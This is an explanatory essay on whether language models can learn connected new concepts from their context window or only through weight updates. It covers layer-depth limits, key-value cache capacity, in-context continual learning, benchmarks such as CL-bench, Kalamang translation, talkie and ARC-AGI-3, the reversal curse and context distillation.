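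The result also doesn't show whether a context taught the network something or merely disturbed it. Its proof doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights and to a context of meaningless words. In both cases the context changes the attention output, and an equivalent change to W exists.

Dherin and colleagues also show that as the context grows one token at a time, the equivalent changes follow the formula for gradient descent. But they define the loss at each step from the change that has already happened. Any sequence of changes to a matrix would fit the formula if the loss were defined this way, so the fit alone doesn't show that the network is reducing its errors.

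Their comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative. They trained a one-layer transformer on linear regression and gave it a new problem with up to 100 examples. In one version they put the examples in the context, and in the other they fine-tuned W on them one at a time. Across 100 trials, the error fell similarly in both versions, and the two changes to W pointed in similar directions. So for this simple problem, learning in context resembled gradient descent in its results as well as its mathematical form. But each input had only two numbers, and the network had trained on thousands of problems of the same kind, so it's hard to say what a similar comparison would show for a language model with an unfamiliar subject.

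### How much new information fits in the activations

Byrnes guessed that activations can hold much less information than weights. GPT-3's full key-value cache, with two vectors per token in each layer, makes this look doubtful:

2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048 ≈ 4.8 billion numbers

But the only new information behind these numbers is the 2,048 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token takes at most log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, to specify, so a full window brings in at most

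2,048 × 15.6 ≈ 32,000 bits

This is about four kilobytes. The cache takes up more than two million times as much space as the information it received.

Even 32,000 bits is an overestimate, because it assumes that every token is equally likely, while ordinary text is fairly predictable. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on newspaper text from the Penn Tree Bank, a standard dataset, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20.5 equally likely words. That is about 4.4 bits per word. A full window holds about 1,400 words, so if they were this predictable, they would contain only about 6,000 bits that were new to GPT-3.

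The same calculation for a window of a million tokens gives at most 15.6 million bits, or about two megabytes. A vocabulary four times as large would add two bits per token and hardly change the result. GPT-3's weights could hold about 350 billion bits at the rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for well-practised facts. That is more than 20,000 times the window's maximum, so Byrnes's guess about quantity was right.

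However, a person learning a new subject needs far less than 350 billion bits of new text. A textbook of 300,000 tokens contains at most about 4.7 million bits, less than a third of what a million-token window can hold. So if a model fails to learn a subject from its textbook, lack of space is not the reason.

The calculation also leaves out everything a model works out for itself. The axioms of Euclid's geometry fit on a page, and the theorems add no information in the sense of bits, because they follow from the axioms. But someone who has worked out the theorems can do much more than someone who has only read the axioms. The tower of ideas that Byrnes described would consist largely of such conclusions. Counting the bits in the input can't show how many conclusions a network could compute, or how many it could keep in a form that later calculations can use.

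The cache does have space for conclusions, and a commenter under Byrnes's 2026 essay argued that the model could store them there. It might come up with a new concept, write an explanation of it, and keep a rich representation of it in the cache for later use. For predicting the next token, the commenter saw little difference in principle between updating the cache and updating the weights, but thought that current models are bad at building such representations and that ordinary training might not teach them how. A further difficulty, which Byrnes considers decisive, is how many layers a network needs to understand a concept that builds on other new concepts.

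Another difference is that the weights are too small to hold the training text, while the cache has far more space than information. The weights' limited space pushes training to find regularities in the text, but nothing forces the cache to compress a new subject into a few general ideas. If the cache does organise new material well, training must have put a procedure for doing so into the weights. This somewhat supports Byrnes's view that the two kinds of storage do different jobs, but it doesn't rule out such a procedure.

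### Several tasks in one window

Storing new knowledge in the context window might at least avoid catastrophic forgetting, since it leaves the weights unchanged. But a system that worked for days between updates, as Shah imagined, would gather material from many tasks in one window, and the tasks can interfere with each other. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, describe mathematically how this happens in a simplified transformer.

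They considered a prompt that contains several linear regression problems in a row, each with its own w and M examples. A single layer of attention without softmax processes the whole prompt, with a mask so that earlier problems can affect later ones but not the reverse. They proved that after t problems, the prediction for a new input x* is

x*ᵀ Γ⁻¹ × (1 / (t(M + 1))) × Σ xᵢyᵢ

The sum includes every example from all t problems, and Γ is a matrix that mainly adjusts for the spread of the inputs. Each example counts equally, whichever problem it belongs to.

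In the simplest case, the inputs are single numbers with a variance of one, there are many examples, and Γ is close to one. The formula then reduces to multiplying x* by the average of the slopes so far. Suppose the first problem is to multiply by 3 and the second is to multiply by −1. After the first problem, the network answers correctly. After the second, it multiplies by 1, which is wrong for both. Its answer to the first problem has changed from 3 times the input to 1 times the input, and Li, Ding and Hu measure the size of this change as forgetting.

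More examples don't solve this. Part of the error in their formula comes from the random choice of examples and shrinks as M grows. The rest comes from the difference between the problems and does not shrink. With slopes of 3 and −1, the average remains 1 even after a million examples of each. With slopes of 3 and 3.2, the average of 3.1 is nearly right for both, and the second problem benefits from twice as much data. Earlier material therefore helps when it is similar enough to the current task and otherwise does harm.

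Li, Ding and Hu report that the order of tasks in the prompt also had a significant effect in their experiments. Without the mask, the network would add up all the examples in the prompt, including those from later problems, so changing the order would make no difference. Unmasked linear attention therefore can't produce this effect, which is a reason not to rely too much on the simplest mathematical models of in-context learning.

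Their proofs don't show that a large language model must average its tasks in this way. Softmax attention can give most of its weight to the relevant examples and almost none to the rest, and later layers can use what earlier layers computed about where a task begins. The prompt in their analysis also doesn't label the problems, so when the final question returns to the first problem, even an ideal learner would have to guess which problem it belongs to. Real prompts usually have headings, instructions or at least a change of subject.

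Li, Ding and Hu cite a more encouraging experiment from 2025, in which Kang and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and varied how the tasks were scheduled and arranged within the prompt. The models retained earlier tasks for a long time and showed less catastrophic forgetting. This suggests that organising the prompt well can prevent much of the interference.

Forgetting in context is also easier to reverse than forgetting in the weights. When gradient descent overwrites what a network learned from an old task, the information may be gone. In a context window, the old examples are still there, and the network has only failed to separate them from the others. A user can repeat the relevant examples or delete the misleading ones, and the next prediction may be right again.

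## Whether text in the context window can teach a connected set of new concepts

Keeping several tasks apart in one context window mostly requires organising the prompt well. Byrnes's main objection would apply even if the window held a single subject, organised as well as possible.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes explained the objection with a thought experiment in the comments under his 2026 essay. Suppose developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data, train the model from scratch, and then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Can the model answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, and then take the subject further? Byrnes firmly predicts that it can't, but nobody has done the experiment.

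Byrnes chose linear algebra because its concepts depend on one another. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. For example, the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The vector (1, 1) is an eigenvector of this matrix because it becomes (3, 3). Someone who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand the definition of an eigenvector, and later chapters of a textbook use both. He points out that a typical sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept with another, so a newcomer can understand almost none of it.

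A student starts in the same position. On Byrnes's account, she makes progress because weeks of study change her brain, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week describes something half familiar in the third. By then she can also understand her own notes, but if she could send them back to herself at the start, she would still need the weeks of study. Byrnes therefore thinks better records of how people learned wouldn't help the model either. He expects it to fail just as badly with the notes Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann made while inventing the subject in the nineteenth century.

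He supported this with three observations. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, some people doing very original work report that language models fall back on familiar ideas, and the models do worse in private codebases full of peculiar, connected details. All three fit his view but also have more ordinary explanations. Training data would be worth buying even if models learned well from context, because processing a textbook again for every user is expensive. A model can also fail in a strange codebase because it never opened the relevant file.

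### A fixed number of steps

Byrnes's reason for expecting failure is that information in a forward pass moves only to higher layers. Let h(l, t) be the vector at layer l and position t. Then

h(l, t) = F_l(h(l − 1, 1), …, h(l − 1, t))

where F_l is the calculation that layer l performs with its weights. Each vector depends only on vectors one layer down, at the same position or earlier ones. What the network computes at position 12 in layer 7 can affect position 72 in layer 8, but not position 72 in layer 4. If the network has L layers, the longest chain of layer calculations that build on each other has L links, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. A longer text gives each layer more to do in parallel, but it doesn't add successive steps.

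Suppose a network needs five layers to form a new concept after it has formed the concepts it depends on. The first five layers could work out what a vector is, the next five what a matrix is, and so on. With 96 layers, the network could build up to 19 such levels, though it also needs some layers to answer the question. Concepts that don't depend on each other can form in the same layers, so the limit is on the number of levels rather than the number of concepts. If each level takes 30 layers, 96 layers are enough for only three levels.

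In the comments on his 2020 essay, Byrnes imagined GPT-3 reaching a new idea in its upper layers and writing something down. He guessed that when the model runs again to produce the next word, it might use 30 of its 96 layers just to recover the idea. A commenter asked whether the other 66 layers wouldn't be enough to build on it, especially since later models would have more. Byrnes agreed that more layers allow more steps beyond the training data, but he thought that inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, many of which make sense only after earlier ones. He said he didn't know how many layers a concept takes or how many layers developers could train, so he couldn't say where the limit lies.

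A commenter in the 2026 discussion said that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most a number of gradient descent steps proportional to D in one forward pass, however long its context, while ordinary training can take millions. This is a good reason to doubt that a forward pass could imitate a long training run step by step, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could reach a similar result, because some long calculations have shortcuts. In linear regression, for example, a formula gives the exact answer that gradient descent only approaches over many steps. Nobody knows whether learning linear algebra has a comparable shortcut.

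### Sending results back to the first layer

The commenter who suggested storing new concepts in the key-value cache (called Alex by another participant) replied that a language model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. The last layer determines the next token, which enters the first layer on the next pass, so results from late layers get back to early ones. If a model with L layers writes T tokens, the longest possible chain grows from L steps to about T × L, or about 96,000 for GPT-3 writing 1,000 tokens. Alex considers this the main point of reasoning models, which write long trains of thought before they answer.

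However, each token GPT-3 generates carries at most 15.6 bits into the next pass, while the vector that produced it has 12,288 entries. The key-value cache keeps results from the upper layers, but only the upper layers of later passes can use them. The first layer's stored keys and values depend only on each token and its position, so the early layers of a new pass can use only shallow representations of earlier tokens.

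Alex thought a good explanation might still teach the model a new concept. If it used only terms the model had learned in training, the early layers might process it easily on later passes, and the vectors at its final full stop could hold a compact representation of the concept. Later tokens could then use that representation from a low layer upwards, leaving most of the network free to process the next idea.

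Developers could train this ability by reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on solving problems using earlier notes, a model might learn to write analogies suited to its own early layers. It might also learn to try several explanations and look at a different one when the first doesn't help. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes such a reward for notes that later runs will use. Alex conceded that current models would fail the linear algebra test and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to build this ability.

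Byrnes answered that the weights are the same on every pass, so the model has to process the textbook and the notes from scratch each time. He sees the notes as just more textbook, and the printed book presumably explains matrices already. To write a useful next token, the model still has to understand the relevant mathematics from this longer textbook in a single pass. He holds that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

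This asks too much of a single pass in some cases. A textbook recipe for the matrix above tells the reader to subtract an unknown λ from the two numbers on the diagonal, multiply them, subtract the product of the other two numbers, and set the result to zero:

(2 − λ)² − 1 = 0

The solutions are 1 and 3, the factors by which the matrix stretches its eigenvectors. Each line follows from the one before by school algebra, so a model could write the solution without any single forward pass representing what an eigenvector is. But Byrnes asked for more than following a recipe, and if a question never mentions eigenvectors, some forward pass has to identify them as useful.

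An explanation can also remove a level by spelling out a definition. Instead of "eigenvector", the notes could refer to a pair of numbers that the rule (a, b) → (2a + b, a + 2b) only multiplies by a constant. This works well for one level, but if each definition uses the previous one twice, spelling out ten levels takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, copies of the first. People avoid this by treating each concept as a unit once they have learned it. Alex and Byrnes disagree about whether a paragraph in the context window can create such a unit low enough in the network, or whether only a change to the weights can.

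| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Within one pass, results never move to a lower layer | Follows from the design of the transformer |
| One pass allows no more successive layer calculations than there are layers | Follows from the design |
| Writing tokens and processing them again removes that limit | Follows from the design |
| With enough tokens, a language model can carry out any algorithm | True in principle, as Byrnes accepts, but he considers it unrealistic in practice |
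| Recovering a new concept from text uses up many layers | Conjecture, with no measurement behind the figure of 30 |
| No text can make a deeply nested concept usable in one pass | Byrnes's conjecture |
| Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write text that does this | Alex's conjecture |

Neither persuaded the other. Alex later found his own proposal somewhat less plausible but still hard to rule out. He also questioned how much it matters, because AI research may need few concepts that its existing fields lack. Byrnes largely convinced another participant, who asked what would change if the first layer could read the last layer's output from the previous token. A sceptic could reply that the first layer's weights would still contain nothing about the new concepts, though an optimist could answer that the weights would only need to contain a way of learning, while the activations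 came to hold the understanding. Byrnes had already said in 2020 that his argument might not apply to a network with this kind of recurrence. The argument from the limit on layers is therefore about transformers, and doesn't rule out the large hidden state that Shah proposed.

### What would count as a new concept

No existing test matches the linear algebra experiment, but several give a model unfamiliar material and keep its weights fixed. Their results can be misleading if the material only combines ideas the model already has. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay about learning after deployment, suggests that in-context learning probably only combines existing ideas, while changes to the weights could form new abstractions.

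Byrnes applies the same distinction to programming. He argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything, do a programming task that takes most people eight hours. This argument could be used to explain away every success. Linear algebra consists of arithmetic and a few ideas about sets, so a determined sceptic could call it a new combination of known ideas too. A fair test needs several levels, with later questions that a model can't answer unless it has grasped concepts from earlier in the text.

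### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred sentences with English translations, then had them translate new sentences.

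The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it shared with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. This looked like strong evidence that a model could learn a language from a book without any change to its weights.

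In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separately tested a grammar book's translated example sentences and its explanations of how the language works. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on translated sentences also matched the performance of a language model that had the book.

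The result fits Byrnes's suspicion that models make poor use of explanations. But a score based on shared characters depends mostly on getting the words right, so a model could understand the grammar and still score little better. Grammatical information did help with tasks that depended on it more directly, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed. The test also contains few new concepts. A language model already knows from training what suffixes, verbs and possessives are, so it only has to learn Kalamang's vocabulary and rules from the book.

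### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from text across many more subjects. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks to go with them. The contexts included the legal system of a fictional country, a new programming language, product manuals and tables of experimental data. To keep the answers out of the models' training data, the experts invented material, altered real material or chose something obscure or very recent. The inputs averaged 10,400 tokens and none exceeded 65,000, so they fitted easily into the context windows of the time.

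Ten models took the test, and on average they solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1. These models date from 2025, so their scores are not a good guide to what the systems of late 2026 can do. The differences between types of task are more useful for judging Byrnes's claim:

- When the context contained laws and regulations to apply, every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40.
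- When it contained a new mathematical system, most models solved fewer than 15 per cent.
- When the models had to find a pattern in data or reason about a simulated environment, they solved about 11 per cent on average.

Byrnes would expect this order, because regulations can be numerous without building on each other much, while a new mathematical system is the closest thing in the benchmark to his textbook. But the mathematical tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to new concepts, such as needing a long proof without a mistake.

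The scoring makes the models look worse than they were. Each task has a checklist with an average of 16.6 items, and an answer counts only if it satisfies all of them. If a model satisfied each item independently with a probability of 92 per cent, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks:

0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

The same scoring makes it harder to tell whether models needed the context. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that almost nothing in them was familiar. But by the same calculation, a model that satisfied 75 per cent of the checklist items would also solve fewer than 1 per cent. The calculation is rough because real checklist items aren't independent.

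Many of the tasks demand careful reading about familiar concepts, as one failure shows. The context described software for controlling delivery drones, and a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods with a function that skipped the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the function didn't exist, but its safe alternative left out the documented request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or its destination. The manual plainly stated what was missing, using new names for familiar things such as drones, clearances and function calls.

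This seems to be typical. More than half of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the context, 61.5 per cent involved misusing it, and 35.3 per cent broke formatting instructions, with many answers failing in several ways. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) later found that 95.5 per cent of the tasks' requirements came from the task or its context, and 71.6 per cent were stated outright. It also tested twelve methods for helping models use the material, and they improved little on giving the model the full text.

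CL-bench also provides a weak test of Alex's argument, because a model that reasons longer writes more tokens and so takes more successive steps. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and GPT-5.2 gained little or did worse on several types of task. The test is weak because extra steps don't help a model that has overlooked a requirement, and these models may not have been trained to write explanations for their own later use.

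Most of CL-bench tests new facts and rules built from familiar concepts. Dou and colleagues similarly describe the model as applying its existing reasoning abilities to new knowledge. They regard the successes as early evidence that models can learn on the spot, which is reasonable for facts and rules. The mathematical systems come closer to new concepts, but the published scores don't show how many levels of new concepts a model had to master for each task.

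### A model that stops at 1930

A model trained only on old text comes closest to Byrnes's design, because whole subjects are missing from its weights. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such a model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Talkie would be unsuitable for a test using linear algebra, since mathematicians were using matrices by the mid-nineteenth century, but it should know nothing about programming a digital computer.

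The researchers therefore tested whether models trained on the old text could learn to write Python, a modern programming language, from examples. They placed randomly chosen Python functions in the context window, followed by a new problem, and gave each model 100 attempts. They also trained models of the same design on modern web text, which includes code. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems, but they improved slowly and steadily with larger training runs.

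Every correct solution was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program already in the context. In the best example, the context contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, which it did by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

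Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but people were writing about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, so the model combined familiar ideas with a notation it had just seen. With 100 attempts, it could also have made a one-character change partly by luck. The test shows that examples can teach a model a little of a new formal language, but not that the model can build one new programming concept on another.

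The experiment also falls short of Byrnes's because the models received examples but no textbook. According to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the model's description on the software-sharing site Hugging Face, Talkie's context window holds 2,048 tokens, the same as GPT-3's. A textbook wouldn't have fit. Talkie is also at a disadvantage because its training text is poor. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning up the text raised this to 70 per cent. If such a model fails, the cause could therefore be weak general ability rather than missing concepts.

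Removing a subject from the training data also proved difficult. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War despite a filter for anachronisms. Some of this probably came from documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. Linear algebra would be harder to remove than this history because it is used throughout physics, statistics, economics and computer graphics. An experimenter would have to remove much of modern science, and a model trained on the remaining text might be so weak that its failure to learn linear algebra from the context window would show little.

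Levine and colleagues plan to train larger models and estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT. With a longer context window, such a model could attempt something close to Byrnes's test using a programming textbook. They also mention a harder test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The model would have to come up with the concepts itself instead of getting them from a textbook as it would in Byrnes's test.

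### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning by acting instead of by reading. A model plays a series of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal from the results of its moves. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent.

The position had changed by September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the first score for comparison with other models.

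The 37-point gap between the harnesses matters more here than the rise since March, because OpenAI could have trained new abilities into its models' weights between March and September. The same model played under both harnesses, so the gap came from how the software handled the record of play. Managing the context well evidently made a large difference to what a model with fixed weights could learn during a game. This supports Shah, who expected a system to work for long periods using activations and external memory.

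ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence against Byrnes. The rules of each game are new to the player, but they involve objects, movement, obstacles and goals, which any large model knows from training. A person can work out the rules in a single sitting, and Byrnes accepts that models may match what people do without time to build up new concepts. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether a model can discover a new combination of familiar ideas, and it is a much better test of this than one that supplies the rules in writing. It doesn't test whether a model can learn a subject that takes people months.

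### 722 mathematical manuscripts

In the 2026 discussion, Byrnes said that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks, despite their impressive results. Some months later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which provide a lot of new material for judging this claim. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

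Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. For those, the remaining question about correctness is whether the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims. OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Specialists have to check those results themselves, which can take a long time for a difficult proof.

Even a fully checked proof leaves Byrnes's claim open, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not whether the proof contains a new concept. The two results that The Next Web mentions answer questions stated in terms mathematicians have used for decades, so a model might have reached them by combining known methods in a way nobody had tried. But an old question can require a new idea. Évariste Galois developed the beginnings of group theory to settle which polynomial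 equations have solutions of a certain form, and mathematicians now use groups in almost every field. If mathematicians adopted a definition from one of the manuscripts for their own problems, that would be a similar sign of a new concept.

The manuscripts are strong evidence that a language model can produce new mathematics, but only indirect evidence about new concepts. It is also unclear how much they show about the context window, because if OpenAI trained the model on its own successful proofs, some of the ideas behind later manuscripts may have come from its weights. Byrnes would then be right that new knowledge has to enter the weights, but his doubt that models could put useful new concepts there without people would seem less justified. He has also pointed out that a proof checker gives a model a reliable signal of success, which human mathematicians did without for most of their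 history and which most other subjects lack.

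## How gradient descent turns activations into weight changes

Byrnes thought GPT-3 would need some way to get information from its activations into its weights. In a limited sense, every training step already does this, because gradient descent calculates the change to a layer's weights from the activations that entered the layer.

### A single update

Take a unit with two weights, w = (0.1, 0.2), and suppose that the earlier layers supply the activation x = (1, 2). The unit's output is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. If the target is 1, the error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope for each weight is the error times the activation that the weight multiplies. For a step size η of 0.1, the update is

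Δw = −η × error × xᵀ = −0.1 × (−0.5) × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.1)

The new weights are (0.15, 0.3), and the same activation now produces an output of 0.75. The update is the activation multiplied by a number whose sign and size depend on the error.

A whole layer works the same way, with a vector of errors, one for each output. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) showed that for a text of n tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of n products, one per token. Each product multiplies the token's activation vector by the error vector passed back to that token. The gradient's rank is therefore at most n. A feed-forward matrix in GPT-3 has about 604 million entries, but ten activation vectors and ten error vectors fully describe its gradient for a ten-token sentence.

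The training procedure first calculates an error for each possible next token at the network's output. For the actual next token, the error is the predicted probability minus one, and for every other token it is the predicted probability. If the network gave "on" a probability of 2 per cent in the kettle sentence, the error for "on" is −0.98. The training procedure then passes the errors back through the layers, using the weights to work out how much each earlier activation contributed.

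Katz and colleagues call the effect of an update on a feed-forward part "imprint and shift". Suppose someone trains a model to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The update adds copies of the current activations to the first matrix, or subtracts them, which changes how strongly that matrix will respond to similar activations. It also shifts the output of the second matrix towards "Paris". Dherin and colleagues' equivalent weight change was also a column times a row, but here the software actually stores the change.

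The update also changes the output for another activation x′ by −η × error × (x · x′), where x · x′ measures how much the two activations overlap. The activation (2, 1) has an overlap of 4 with (1, 2), so its output rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The activation (2, −1) has an overlap of zero, so its output stays at 0. If 0.4 was the right output for (2, 1), the update has made the unit less accurate on that input, an effect called forgetting.

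This is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. The same overlap also lets a network generalise. If the right answer for (2, 1) had also been higher than 0.4, the update would have improved the network's output for it without further training. The update rule uses only the current example, so it changes the weights in the same way whether the overlap is useful or harmful.

### What is missing during use

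A deployed model computes activations just as it does in training. But five things stand between those activations and a useful permanent change:

1. An error signal. A training text contains the right next token, whereas a model that has just worked something out usually has no right answer to compare it with.
2. A choice of what to keep. Most of what passes through a context window is wrong, private, or useful only once.
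3. Integration with existing knowledge. If a bridge closes to lorries, the model's routes and journey times should change as well as its answer to a question about the bridge.
4. Protection of old knowledge. Updates for new material overlap with what the weights already encode.
5. An early enough update. If a model needs a new idea to finish this afternoon's problem, training overnight comes too late.

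The error signal is a harder problem than it may seem, because a model can't get one simply by training on its own text. Suppose it gives "on" a probability of 90 per cent, and the software picks a token at random in line with the model's probabilities and uses it as the target. The error for "on" is −0.1 in nine cases out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth, so the average is

0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

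Training a model on text sampled from its own predictions doesn't, on average, push the weights in any direction. The target has to differ from what the model would have predicted. For example, a person could correct the model's text, the model's attempts could be filtered with a test, or the model could have extra information in its context window when it produces the target.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) concludes that researchers still have no systematic way to decide which capabilities belong in the weights, which belong in an external memory, and which a system should use once and discard. It also notes that a memory store gets worse if nobody removes anything, because old and poor entries crowd out the useful ones.

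### Learning a fact in one direction

Fine-tuning on a new text provides an error signal at every token. But the model often learns to complete the sentences without being able to use the facts in them.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3 itself in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned it on invented facts about celebrities. In one group of documents the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another the description came first. Each of these two groups had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the same order. A third group gave other facts in both orders, which should have helped the model learn that such facts can be reversed. They then asked the model about the facts in the first two groups, using new wording.

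| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is partly a result of the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are harder to explain this way, because when given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. A much larger dataset didn't help. But when a fact was in the context window, models could reverse it easily.

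The update rule makes this less surprising. When the name comes first, the update combines the errors in predicting the description with activations computed from the name, which strengthens the path from name to description. When the model predicts the name, the mask prevents it from using the description, which comes later in the text. So no update strengthens the path from description to name, and the model has to learn it separately.

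Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in facts about real people. When they asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and because OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about individuals. But Llama models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

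The reversal failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. For the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only the normal way. So weights can hold a fact in a form that works in both directions, but ordinary next-token training on one wording doesn't produce that form.

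### The same facts in the context window

In-context learning and fine-tuning are hard to compare fairly because a model usually gets much more material in one than in the other. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares them using the same material. The researchers either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or placed the dataset in its context window, then asked it questions that required some inference.

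The model reversed Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented celebrities almost perfectly when the facts were in its context window. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero and tended to choose names that had been targets during training, regardless of the description it received. In another test, the model had to draw conclusions from pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning did better than chance, but in-context learning did much better.

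Lampinen and colleagues' largest test is closer to the connected knowledge that interests Byrnes. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, replaced the words with invented ones, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. One article might say that gruds are abmes and another that abmes are rony, so the model could infer that gruds are rony. In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning by itself now did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in the structure supported the same conclusion. Both methods had trouble with a category when the only fact given about it was which larger category it belonged to.

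The comparison wasn't perfectly even. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context window, because the model did worse with more text there. The articles repeated some facts, so less information was lost than that fraction suggests. The researchers also tested only one model, which is now old. Still, the result counts against a simple contrast between flexible learning in the weights and limited learning in activations, because learning in activations was more flexible when there was little new material. It fits better with Byrnes's 2020 prediction that gradient descent would need many texts using a concept, not just one explanation of it.

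Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's in-context learning to improve the fine-tuning. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked it what followed from one document in light of the others. Fine-tuning on the model's output along with the original text raised the score on the celebrities to nearly the in-context level, and it beat in-context learning in many of the tests with invented categories. Here information passes from activations to weights in something like the way Byrnes had in mind. The model works out a conclusion while the text is in its context window and writes it down, and gradient descent then stores it in the weights.

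*New News* (2025) found a similar gap with made-up news about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and narrowed it by training the model on questions and answers it had written about each item. This training worked less well when the news item came before the questions and answers in the context. The reason may be that the model already predicts the answers well with the news in its context, so the errors are small and the update rule barely changes the weights.

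### The model with the text as teacher

Byrnes sketched a way to make this transfer in the comments on his 2020 essay, though he said he was just brainstorming. In his scenario, GPT-N, some later version of GPT-3, has a glimmer of an insight. A person working with it understands the insight and writes 20 example paragraphs that rely on it. Fine-tuning on those paragraphs puts the insight into the model's weights, and the process repeats with the next insight. The person decides what is worth keeping and supplies the error signal.

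Context distillation gives most of the person's job to the model. One copy, the teacher, has a text in its context window, and another copy, the student, does not. Both get the same question, and training changes the student's weights until its answers match the teacher's. If the teacher gives token k the probability qₖ and the student gives it pₖ, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

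KL(q ‖ p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The error at the student's output is pₖ − qₖ, which is the difference the text made to the prediction.

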